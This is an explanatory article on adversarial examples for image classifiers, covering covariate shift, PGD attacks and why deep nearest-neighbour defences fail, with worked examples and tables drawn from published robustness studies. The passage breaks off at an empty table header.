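# Covariate shift between clean and adversarial inputs, and why nearest-neighbour classifiers fail to track it

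## How do nearest-neighbour classifiers work, and how does covariate shift explain their failure?

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by finding the most similar examples in a reference set of labelled examples and taking a vote among their labels. It keeps these examples rather than reducing them to a fixed set of weights, as a neural network does, so anyone can look up the neighbours behind a decision. Researchers have tried the method as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels them.

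In *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, Wang, Chen and Hero (2021) tested a defence that attached a nearest-neighbour search to an image-recognition network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it correctly labelled 91.78% of the clean test images but only 0.06% of the attacked ones. They attributed the failure to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. They argued that attacked images lie further from the clean training data than clean test images do, so a reference set of clean examples represents them badly.

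### The nearest-neighbour vote

The idea is about a thousand years old. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace it to the *Book of Optics*, which the scholar Alhazen wrote in the early eleventh century, and credit the modern version to a 1951 technical report by Fix and Hodges. That version, the k-nearest-neighbour rule, needs a way to represent each input as a list of numbers, a distance between such lists, and a whole number k. Given a new input x, the classifier sorts the reference set by distance from x, keeps the k closest examples and counts their labels. With two classes, coded 0 and 1, it computes the average

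η̂(x) = (1/k) · [Y₍₁₎(x) + Y₍₂₎(x) + … + Y₍ₖ₎(x)],

where Y₍ᵢ₎(x) is the label of the i-th closest example, and outputs 1 if the average is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the most common label among the k wins.

With k = 5, a nearest-neighbour classifier for handwritten digits labels a new image by a vote among the five closest stored images. If their labels are 3, 3, 8, 3 and 5, it outputs 3. If someone then alters the new image slightly, two of the stored 3s may drop out of the closest five and two more 8s may replace them. The labels are now 3, 8, 8, 8 and 5, so the output is 8. The stored images are the same as before, but altering the new image changed which of them voted.

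A larger k reduces the effect of an occasional mislabelled example, but it also includes votes from more distant examples, whose labels may differ. When k equals the size of the reference set, every input gets the same label. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, as the reference set grows without limit, the rule's error rate is at most twice the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Their guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the stored ones, and an attacker's inputs need not come from that distribution.

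The rule also always returns k neighbours, however distant they are, so an input far from everything in the reference set still gets a label, and the vote can look as decisive as it would for a nearby one. Alhazen's description, as Chen and Shah note, included an option to reject an input too unlike anything seen before. A variant that counts only the examples within a fixed radius can also find no neighbours.

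### Searching in a network's features

Raw pixels make a poor basis for distance, since two photographs of the same dog in different positions can differ at almost every pixel. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, moved the search into a neural network's features, the numbers that each of its layers computes from an input. Early layers typically pick up simple shapes and colours, and later ones pick up whole objects. Their classifier, DkNN for short, works on a network that has already finished training:

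1. Pass every training example through the network and store the output of each layer, together with the example's label.
2. Pass the test input through the same network and record its output at each layer.
3. At each layer, find the k training examples whose stored outputs are closest to that of the test input.
4. Combine the labels of all these neighbours into one prediction.

Papernot and McDaniel use k = 75 and measure closeness by cosine similarity (based on the angle between two lists of numbers), with a hashing scheme to speed up the search. Wang and colleagues use Euclidean distance, and each layer gives class c the score K_c / K, where K_c is the number of the K neighbours at that layer that belong to class c. The classifier adds the scores over the chosen layers and outputs the class with the highest total. With K = 5 and two layers, suppose the neighbours at the earlier layer are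 four 3s and one 8, and those at the later layer are two 3s and three 8s. The digit 3 scores 4/5 + 2/5 = 1.2 and the digit 8 scores 1/5 + 3/5 = 0.8, so the output is 3, even though the later layer alone would give 8.

The original DkNN uses a more elaborate rule. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, that carry a different label. It then compares this count with the counts for held-out clean examples whose labels are known. The candidate's p-value is the share of held-out examples with at least as much disagreement, and DkNN predicts the candidate with the highest p-value. In practice, this is mostly the same label as the one with the highest summed score. Every neighbour either agrees or disagrees with a candidate, so the label with the highest summed score also has the least disagreement, and less disagreement never lowers a p-value. Given the same neighbours,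 the two rules can differ only where p-values tie.

What the comparison with held-out examples adds is a warning signal. Papernot and McDaniel call the winner's p-value its credibility, and a low value marks an input that the training data support poorly. They meant DkNN at least partly as an alarm of this kind. The 0.06% above is an adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked test examples that a classifier labels correctly, and an alarm earns nothing on that measure. (The matching figure for clean test examples is the standard accuracy.)

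Papernot and McDaniel argue that searching for neighbours at several layers makes an attack harder. They reason that an attacked image starts out, as pixels, close to images of its true class. If the network misclassifies it, some layer must have moved it to the wrong class, and the neighbours' labels should change at that point. To fool the DkNN, an attacker would have to bring the image close to wrong-class examples at every layer, including the early ones that track simple visual detail. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the early layers. A search confined to late layers loses most of that protection, because the small changes to the input have by then grown through the earlier layers.

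### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The standard recipe for making adversarial examples comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). For each input x, the attacker chooses a perturbation δ from an allowed set and submits x + δ in place of x. For images, the set usually contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is called the perturbation budget. The budget is meaningful only when given with the pixel scale. On CIFAR-10, a common choice is ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues use ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Wang and colleagues use 80 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is equivalent to about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale.

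Within that budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage. The measure of damage is the network's loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network, with weights θ, puts less probability on the correct label y. Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the loss in small moves. Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point within the budget and then repeat three operations:

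1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so each pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount.
3. Project back into the budget: reset any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.

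The update is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))], where Π is the projection. Training on CIFAR-10 uses seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8. If, for simplicity, a pixel starts at its original value of 120, seven upward steps would carry it to 134, but the projection keeps it at 128 from the fourth step on.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not exclude rare, isolated points with a far higher loss. Taking more steps can also strengthen the attack. One of their hardened CIFAR-10 networks had an adversarial accuracy of 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The loss in the formula is the network's own, so standard PGD does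 not account for a neighbour search attached to the network, although an attacker who knows about the search can target it instead.

The hardening itself is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated afresh as training proceeds. Its objective is a minimax problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst allowed perturbation of each training example (in practice, the worst that PGD can find). The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average of those worst-case losses. Training for robustness can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached a standard accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training but 87.3% after adversarial training, and very small networks trained adversarially assigned every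 input to the same class.

Adversarial training changes a DkNN's features, and hence all the distances between examples, but not which examples are stored in its reference set. The method Wang and colleagues propose changes both the features and the reference set, so a gain from the whole method may not come from the new reference set.

### What covariate shift means

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and use, while p(y|x), the probability of each label y for a given input x, stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labelled a cat, but the training data contain no drawings. A nearest-neighbour classifier would have to label the cartoon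 by its closest photographs, which might match its flat background better than its animal.

Some definitions of covariate shift, such as the one in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), also require that every input that can occur in use could have occurred in training, even if rarely. This matters because the standard correction weights each training example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, an input that never occurs in training would need an infinite weight. Reweighting the clean data could therefore in principle correct the shift if images like the attacked ones are rare among clean images, but if they never occur there, the examples have to come from somewhere else.

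p(y|x) stays the same only if the attacker's perturbation budget is small enough. At ε = 8, a picture of a cat still looks like a cat. But Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, and a grey image has no correct label.

### The argument of 2021 as three claims

Wang and colleagues use covariate shift to explain why a DkNN with a clean reference set fails under attack, and to justify changing that set. Their reasoning comes down to three claims, each open to test:

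1. An attack enlarges the shift. Measured from the clean training data, attacked test inputs have shifted further than clean test inputs have.
2. Clean neighbours therefore misrepresent attacked inputs. When every neighbour comes from clean data, the vote fails to capture the distribution of the attacked inputs.
3. Adding adversarial examples to the reference set helps. The new examples are attacked copies of the training images under their original, correct labels.

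Wang and colleagues motivate their method with this argument in one short paragraph. They do not measure the shift, and they phrase the third claim as a question before turning to experiments. In their conclusion, they leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

The paper's first claim is that adversarial perturbations are intended to widen the gap between attacked inputs and the clean examples of their class. This is less obvious than it may look, because PGD is designed to increase the loss, and its formula contains no distance to the training data. The gap may well widen as a side effect, by an amount that could differ between pixels and features and from layer to layer.

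The weakest part of the argument is the step from the first claim to the second. A k-nearest-neighbour vote depends only on the order of the distances. If an attack moved an input away from every stored example by the same amount, its k nearest neighbours would be the same and so would its label. For the label to change, some examples of a wrong class must become closer to the input than examples of the right class. A large shift could happen without causing this, while a small shift near the border between two classes could cause it.

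The third claim could hold even if the first two are wrong. Attacked copies of the training images put correctly labelled points in the regions where the attack tends to push inputs, which might improve the vote whether or not those regions are unusually far from the clean data.

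## Are adversarial inputs a covariate shift, and how large is it?

Attacked images are a covariate shift if they follow a different distribution from clean images and each image keeps its correct label. Both conditions probably hold on CIFAR-10, where attacks can usually change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. On MNIST, the usual limit is large enough for some digits to change class. The size of the shift is harder to establish because it varies with the network, the attack and the quantity researchers measure.

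### Does the correct label survive?

Wang and colleagues take it for granted that attacked images keep their labels. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, state the condition explicitly. Their defence screens incoming batches of images for signs of attack and removes noise from the suspicious ones. Its theory uses two labelling functions: f_C gives the correct label of an input in the clean data, and f_A gives the correct label of an input in the attacked data. Two assumptions connect them, for every perturbation δ within the budget ε:

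1. f_A(x + δ) = f_A(x), so no allowed perturbation changes the correct label within the attacked data.
2. f_A(x + δ) = f_C(x), so an attacked image has the same correct label as the clean image it came from.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that f_C(x) = f_A(x) for every x, which is the label condition of covariate shift. Assumption 2 alone implies this, because an unaltered image (δ = 0) is within the budget, so the two functions must agree on x itself. Assumption 1 then follows.

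They call these assumptions "more like inherent truths", because an attack that changed the true class would not be a valid attack. This makes the assumptions true by definition, but we can't use that definition to check whether a chosen ε is small enough. The assumptions also can't hold around every possible image. A long series of tiny changes can turn any picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so at least one of those changes must alter the label. At most, the assumptions can hold around clean images, and only if clean images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, an image halfway between two of them would be within ε of both and would need both labels.

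In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether changes within common MNIST budgets can alter which digit people see. Their program slightly rotated and shifted training images from other classes, picked the one closest to the original digit, and altered the original towards it. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed in with ordinary digits. An attempt succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

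At ε = 0.3, 21% of the attempts succeeded, and at ε = 0.4, 37% did. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand instead, the success rates were 26% and 88%. All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling cannot explain these results. The figures are minimums, because a better search might find a class-changing perturbation for digits where this search failed.

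The experiment showed that one network's proof of robustness, though correct, covered perturbations that changed the right answer. For 87% of the test digits, the proof guaranteed that the network would output the original label under any perturbation up to ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave the altered digit only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

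Wang and colleagues use a budget of about 0.31 on MNIST, so by this evidence at least a fifth of their digits could change class within the budget. Those digits did not necessarily change class, because Tramèr and colleagues searched for perturbations that change the class, whereas PGD searches for perturbations that raise a network's loss. Covariate shift concerns only the images that the attack generates, so the label condition remains unproven for MNIST at a budget of 0.3.

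The covariate-shift assumption is safer for CIFAR-10, because the problems Tramèr and colleagues report there start at budgets larger than the usual 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They cite work by Sharif and colleagues, who could reliably fool human labellers with changes of 25, and by Tsipras and colleagues, who could blend one class into another at 32.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding a distance that respects the classes, to replace the pixel-by-pixel budget, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Such a distance would always put an image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class, so each image would have a safe budget in that distance. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the same distance would also label every image correctly with a single stored example per class.

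Ambiguous images can also break the label condition, even at small budgets. Suppose people read a smudged digit as a 4 half the time and as a 9 half the time. PGD pushes each copy of the image away from its recorded label, so the copies labelled 4 and the copies labelled 9 move in different directions. The label can then be inferred from the direction of the push, though it was ambiguous in the clean image, so p(y|x) has changed. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by giving every input exactly one correct label. The effect should be small for digits as clear as those in MNIST.

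### The shift depends on the network under attack

In an ordinary covariate shift, such as from photographs to cartoons, the new inputs do not depend on the classifier. But PGD computes its perturbations from a network's weights, so attacking two networks trained on the same photographs produces two different distributions of images. Changing the attack or its perturbation budget also changes the distribution.

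An attacker does not need the target network's exact weights to make adversarial examples. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who knows only how the defender trained the network. The attacker trains similar networks, called surrogates, and makes adversarial examples against them. Examples that fool several surrogates at once are considerably more likely to fool the real target. The shift in these examples works against a family of similar networks rather than just one.

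Ge and colleagues point out that an attacker can shift the test distribution after training, and the attacker can shift it again in response to a defence. Any measurement of the shift therefore applies only to one network, one attack and one budget. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their theory by considering a set of possible adversarial distributions.

### How much damage can a shift of a given size do?

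With the labels fixed, Zhang and colleagues can relate the size of the shift to the number of errors it causes. They consider a classifier h with two classes. Its clean risk R_C(h) is the probability that it mislabels a clean input, and its adversarial risk R_A(h) is the same probability for an attacked input. They measure the shift by the L1 distance between the clean distribution D_C and the attacked distribution D_A:

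d₁(D_C, D_A) = 2 · max over sets B of |P_C(B) − P_A(B)|.

Here B is any set of inputs, and P_C(B) and P_A(B) are the probabilities that a clean input and an attacked input fall in it. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. The bound is

R_A(h) ≤ R_C(h) + d₁(D_C, D_A).

If a classifier mislabels 5% of clean inputs and the distance is 0.1, it mislabels at most 15% of attacked ones.

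Let B be the set of inputs that h mislabels. B is the same in both domains because the correct labels are the same. The clean risk is P_C(B) and the adversarial risk is P_A(B), so they differ by at most the largest difference between P_C and P_A on any set, which is half the L1 distance. The bound would therefore hold with d₁/2 in place of d₁. It doesn't need the extra constant found in similar bounds for ordinary changes of domain, where the correct labels may differ too.

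The bound gives no information when the shift is large, and almost any attack causes a large shift in L1 distance. For example, suppose the clean data are four points on a line, each with probability 1/4, with 0 and 1 in class A and 10 and 11 in class B. An attack moves every point by 2 towards the other class, to 2 and 3 for class A and 8 and 9 for class B. The clean and attacked sets share no points, so the L1 distance is 2, its maximum. The bound then allows a risk of up to 2, although no risk can exceed 1.

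A nearest-neighbour classifier that stores the four clean points still labels every attacked point correctly, even though the attacked points are on average 1.5 away from their closest stored example. The points 2 and 3 are closest to the stored 1, and the points 8 and 9 are closest to the stored 10.

The same is true of real images. A finite collection of clean images normally has no image in common with a collection of altered copies, so the L1 distance between them is 2 whether the attack changed each pixel by 8 grey levels or by 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is very hard to estimate from samples, and in practice they measure the shift by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities.

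That substitution weakens one of their arguments. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to evade a detector must make the distributions more alike, and that the bound then limits the damage. But the bound uses the L1 distance, while their detector measures MMD. Suppose the clean points lie at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and the attack moves each by 0.01. The two sets interleave, so their average similarities are almost equal and the MMD is close to zero. The L1 distance is still 2, so the bound doesn't limit the number of errors.

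### Measuring a shift with MMD

MMD starts from a kernel, a function κ(a, b) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With x and x′ drawn from the clean distribution and y and y′ from the attacked one, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(y, y′)] − 2E[κ(x, y)].

The first two terms are the average similarities within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. If the within-group averages are 0.8 and 0.7 and the between-group average is 0.6, then MMD² = 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.2 = 0.3. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

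Two random samples from the same distribution also differ a little, so a measured value means nothing until one knows how large it would be by chance. A permutation test supplies this comparison:

1. Compute the MMD between a sample of clean images and the new batch.
2. Mix all the images together, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the MMD again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
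4. Flag the batch if the original value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

With 100 shuffles and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the test flags a batch only if at most four of the shuffled values match or exceed the original. If the batch comes from the same distribution as the clean sample, the test flags it no more than 5% of the time. The test's power is the share of attacked batches it flags.

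Researchers have applied MMD to adversarial examples since at least 2017, when Grosse and colleagues used it as a detector. That same year, Carlini and Wagner showed how to bypass ten detection methods. By 2021, Gao and colleagues had increased the test's power by comparing features from the network under attack. Zhang and colleagues train the kernel on clean and adversarial examples to separate them as well as possible. This improves detection but makes the MMD value a poor measure of the shift's size, because the kernel has been tuned to find a difference.

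### Comparing attacked batches with a harmless shift

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *USAD*. They argue that MMD detects this shift poorly because it mainly responds to changes in a distribution's centre. In their experiments, clean and attacked batches had largely overlapping MMD values even though the features of the attacked images were clearly more spread out. They therefore built two other tests that use features from the layer just before a network's output and set their thresholds by permutation.

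The spread test (their name is variance discrepancy) compares how widely the features of each group scatter. For a group of images it computes

V = E[κ(f(x), f(x))] − E[κ(f(x), f(x′))],

where f(x) stands for the features of x. With a Gaussian kernel, the first term is always 1, so V is 1 minus the average similarity between different images in the group. The test statistic is the squared difference between V for the clean sample and V for the batch.

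The noise test (perturbation-based covariance discrepancy) measures how unstable the features are. It adds random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary together across the noisy copies, and uses MMD to compare these patterns between the groups. Attacked images often lie close to the border between two classes, where a little noise can change the features a lot. Zhou and colleagues' full method combines the two tests, using weights that account for their correlation.

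They first checked the tests on an artificial two-dimensional problem. When they widened the scatter of the points but kept their distance from the border fixed, the spread statistic rose from 0.0035 to 0.2178 and the noise statistic stayed at zero. When they moved the points closer to the border without widening the scatter, the noise statistic rose from zero to 1.64 and the spread statistic hardly changed.

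Zhou and colleagues made the comparison that bears most directly on covariate shift, using a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10. They took the harmless shift from CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set of clean photographs in the same ten classes, and the adversarial shift from PGD at ε = 4/255 (4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale). They drew 30 clean samples of 100 images and compared each with 100 batches of 50 images.

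| | CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged | PGD batches flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test | 7.77% | 100% | 0.9996 |
| Spread test | 9.75% | 100% | 1.0000 |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked batch scores higher than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10.1 batch, so a value of 1 means perfect separation. When Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches caused an alarm, the noise test still detected 99.57% of the PGD batches and the spread test 99.93%.

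PGD changed the distribution of this network's features more than the switch to CIFAR-10.1 did. But CIFAR-10.1 is a weak comparison, because the tests flagged its batches only slightly more often than the 5% expected with no shift. A blurred or cartoon version of CIFAR-10 would have better shown how the adversarial shift compares with a large natural one.

Perfect separation also doesn't imply a large shift. If every harmless batch scored 0.010 and every attacked batch scored 0.011, the AUROC would be 1 even though the difference was tiny. A test's power depends as much on the test and the batch size as on the shift. For the same PGD attack at a budget of 4/255, with batches of 10 images, the 2021 version of the MMD test flagged 29.2% of the attacked batches and the spread test flagged all of them. With batches of 50, the MMD test flagged 83.2%.

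Another reason for caution is that the features came from the network under attack. Its last layer computes the label from these features alone, so an attack that changes the label must also change the features. The result is still relevant to a DkNN, which searches the features of the network it defends, but the shift could be much smaller in raw pixels or in another network's features.

Wang and colleagues' argument depends on the distance from an attacked image to the nearest clean examples, which none of these statistics measures. A wider scatter suggests that attacked images have moved away from the clean data, and Zhou and colleagues interpret it that way. They also point out that an attack can make features less scattered. Attacked images that bunch together could lie very close to stored clean examples, including examples of the wrong class.

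### Do stronger attacks cause larger shifts?

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much four attacks changed the spread, using a much smaller budget of ε = 1/255 and batches of 50. The change is the absolute difference in V between the attacked batch and the clean sample.

| Attack | Change in spread | Batches flagged by the spread test |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.0464 | 26.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0699 | 50.7% |
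| PGD | 0.0800 | 65.3% |
| FGSM | 0.1402 | 79.4% |

These numbers come closer than the AUROC to measuring the size of the shift. V is 1 minus the average similarity between images, so PGD changed that average by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the scale depends on the width of the kernel, the figures are useful mainly for comparing the attacks.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changed the spread three times as much as AutoAttack did. This is surprising because FGSM is the crudest of the four methods, taking a single step where PGD takes many, while AutoAttack combines four separate attacks and researchers commonly use it as a demanding test of robustness. If a larger shift made an attack more effective, we would expect the opposite order. A proper test would compare each attack's success rate with its shift, but these results make it doubtful that the size of the shift explains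 the errors.

Detection rates also depend on the budget, though not in exact proportion. In a separate experiment with five-step PGD, the spread test flagged 76.9% of the batches at ε = 1/255, 77.7% at 2/255 and all of them at 3/255. The noise test flagged 34.4%, 17.5% and 31.3% at the same budgets. Adding MMD to the combined test lowered its power at 1/255 from 76.9% to 61.1%, so the signal MMD added at that budget was too weak to make up for the extra noise.

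### Diluted batches

In all these experiments, every image in an attacked batch was adversarial. Real traffic would mix clean and adversarial images, and the shift shrinks as the share of clean images grows. When 10 of the 50 images in a batch were attacked at ε = 4/255, the spread test flagged 77.8% of the batches, the combined test 35.0%, and the 2021 MMD test 5.2%, which is about its false-alarm rate.

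At ε = 8/255, Zhou and colleagues diluted the batches further and tried to compensate by making them larger. These are the shares that the combined test flagged:

| Share of attacked images | Batches of 50 | Batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

Larger batches help only to a limited extent. The difference between the distributions shrinks in proportion to the share of attacked images, and the number of images needed grows in inverse proportion to the square of that share, so halving the share requires about four times as many. The relevant number is the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), for n clean images and m images in the batch. With n = 100, this is about 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it stays below 100 however large the batch is. Reaching 100 or more requires a larger clean sample.

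Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own defence. When a batch contained only a few attacked images, the detector often classified the whole batch as clean, and accuracy on the mixture fell from over 90% to about 80%.

A batch test can show that attacked images differ from clean ones on average without showing whether any particular attacked image is unusual. Wang and colleagues' explanation requires individual attacked images to be unusual, because a nearest-neighbour classifier labels one image at a time.

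### Attacks that keep the shift small

PGD is not designed to hide the shift it causes, so Zhou and colleagues also tested modified versions that raise the network's loss while reducing the statistic that the detector measures. At ε = 4/255, with batches of 50, the power of the spread test fell from 100% to 61.4% and that of the noise test from 100% to 91.4%, but the combined test still flagged every batch. With batches of 10, the power of the combined test fell from 100% to 81.8% and that of the spread test from 100% to 18.6%.

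A modified Carlini–Wagner attack was more effective. It searches for the smallest perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector, with no fixed perturbation budget. Zhou and colleagues allowed 200 steps per image. With batches of 50, the noise test detected 41.5% of the attacked batches and the combined test detected 44.8%. A recent detector that tests images individually detected none of the attacked images.

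Evasion may account for only part of that drop, because the perturbations were also small. Their average Euclidean length was 0.072. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation at ε = 4/255 can be as long as 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image, about twelve times as much. Such small changes might have been hard to detect even if the attack had not been designed to evade detection. Either way, an attacker can cause errors with a much smaller shift than standard PGD produces, so the PGD measurements do not show how large a shift an attack needs.

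## Why do neighbours drawn from clean data give the wrong label?

To change a nearest-neighbour label, an attacker has to move the input closer to examples of a wrong class than to examples of its own. How large a change this takes depends on how much farther the input starts from the wrong class than from its own, and that gap can be wide in pixels but narrow in a network's features.

### How far an input must move

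Consider the simplest version of the classifier, which copies the label of the single closest stored example (k = 1). Let a be the distance from a test input to the closest example of its own class, and let b be the larger distance to the closest example of any other class. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the triangle inequality limits how much each distance can change:

1. The own-class example that was a away is now at most a + r away.
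2. Every other-class example was at least b away and is now at least b − r away.
3. The label therefore stays the same as long as a + r < b − r, which means r < (b − a)/2.

*On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) proves this condition for Euclidean distance. For example, suppose the reference set holds one example of class A at position 0 on a line and one of class B at position 10. A test point of class A lies at 3, so a = 3, b = 7 and (b − a)/2 = 2. Moving the point by 2 towards B takes it to 5, halfway between the stored examples, and its predicted label changes only if it moves further.

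In more than one dimension, the input is often safer than the condition guarantees. Put the stored examples at (0, 0) and (6, 0) and the test point at (0, 4). Then a is 4, b is about 7.2 and the guarantee is 1.6, but the border between the classes is the line x = 3, which is 3 away from the test point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) gives the exact answer for k = 1. Each stored example has a cell of points that are closer to it than to any other stored example, and the size of the smallest successful perturbation is the distance from the input to the nearest cell of a wrong-class example.

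The same reasoning works for a vote. With two classes and k = 5, the label is correct as long as the third-closest example of the right class is closer than the third-closest example of the wrong class. The guarantee is again (b − a)/2, where a and b are now the distances to those two examples.

Distance from the clean data, which is central to Wang and colleagues' argument, is only half of this condition. An input 30 from its own class and 70 from the other is ten times as isolated as the test point on the line, yet an attacker would have to move it by at least 20 to change its label. An input 0.10 from its own class and 0.12 from the other is very close to the clean data, but a move slightly larger than 0.01 might change its label.

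Clean neighbours can be robust to attack when images are compared in raw pixels. Hagai and Weiss paired up the classes of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to make 135 two-class problems. They found that a one-neighbour classifier that stored only clean images had higher adversarial accuracy, averaged over several types of attack, than TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training.

Part of the one-neighbour classifier's advantage came from the variety of attacks. Hagai and Weiss took a network that its developers had hardened against changes of up to 8 per pixel, and let the attacker make changes with the same maximum Euclidean length but no limit per pixel. The network's adversarial accuracy fell below 5%. The one-neighbour classifier's guarantee doesn't depend on which perturbations its designer expected.

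These results show that a reference set of clean images isn't enough to cause the failure, but they don't make pixel search a practical defence. Telling two classes apart is much easier than telling ten apart, and pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, similarly found that a nearest-neighbour classifier using MNIST pixels resisted most adversarial examples made for other types of classifier, although it was not immune.

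### How a network enlarges a small change

A DkNN searches for neighbours in feature space, where a small change to the input can move a point a long way. Suppose each input has two coordinates, u and v, and a network computes a single feature, z = u + 5v. All clean inputs have v = 0, so their feature is z = u. The stored examples are at z = 0 for class A and z = 10 for class B, and the test point is at z = 3, as before.

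An attacker now raises v from 0 to 0.5 and leaves u alone. In the input space, the test point moves from (3, 0) to (3, 0.5), where it is still about 3.0 from the class A example and 7.0 from the class B example. A nearest-neighbour search in input space would return the right label. In feature space, the point moves by 2.5, from 3 to 5.5. It is now closer to 10 than to 0, so the label changes to B.

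The damage comes from stretching a direction in which clean inputs do not vary. Stretching every direction fivefold would have been harmless, because all distances would have grown by the same factor and the order of the neighbours would not have changed. Testing the network on clean inputs would not reveal the problem, because v = 0 for those inputs and any weight on v gives the same features.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves a related result for two-layer networks. When the data span fewer dimensions than the input space, training on clean data leaves a network more vulnerable in the directions the data do not span, without affecting its performance on new clean samples.

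The (b − a)/2 condition can account for this stretching. Suppose that an input change of length r never moves the features by more than C · r, where C is the network's Lipschitz constant. If a and b are measured in feature space, the label is safe for any input change smaller than (b − a)/(2C). In the example, C is about 5.1, so the guarantee shrinks from 2 to about 0.39.

A designer can also choose a distance to resist attacks. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) starts from the finding that imperceptible changes to an input can fool a nearest-neighbour classifier, and describes how to learn a distance with robustness as an explicit goal.

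### From early layers to late ones

If the network's stretching causes the wrong labels, the neighbours of adversarial inputs should become less reliable in later layers. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they ran a separate nearest-neighbour search on each of the five convolutional blocks of VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, using CIFAR-10 and a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 8. Accuracy on clean inputs rose from block to block, while accuracy on adversarial inputs dropped steeply.

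These results appear as curves, with exact figures only for searches that combined two layers. The search over blocks 3 and 4 scored 91.78% on clean images and 0.06% on attacked ones, while the network alone scored 92.24% and 0.06%. On MNIST, with a smaller network, the DkNN scored 98.78% and 0.06%, and the network alone 99.06% and 0%. In these layers, the neighbour search added almost no protection to the network.

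The reference set held the same clean images at every layer while the features changed, so its contents alone can't explain why adversarial accuracy fell with depth. Wang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network's features lack robustness, which is why they use adversarial training. This is separate from their argument about covariate shift.

The two explanations are compatible if the attacked images drift further from the clean ones at each layer. But then the network creates most of the shift, and better features might remove it without changing the reference set.

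Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) give figures for individual layers of VGG16 in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*. They stored 200 randomly chosen clean images per class and attacked the network with ε = 0.3. The images appear to be MNIST digits, because the network's accuracy under FGSM matches the figure they report for MNIST.

| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 |
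|---|---|---|---|---|
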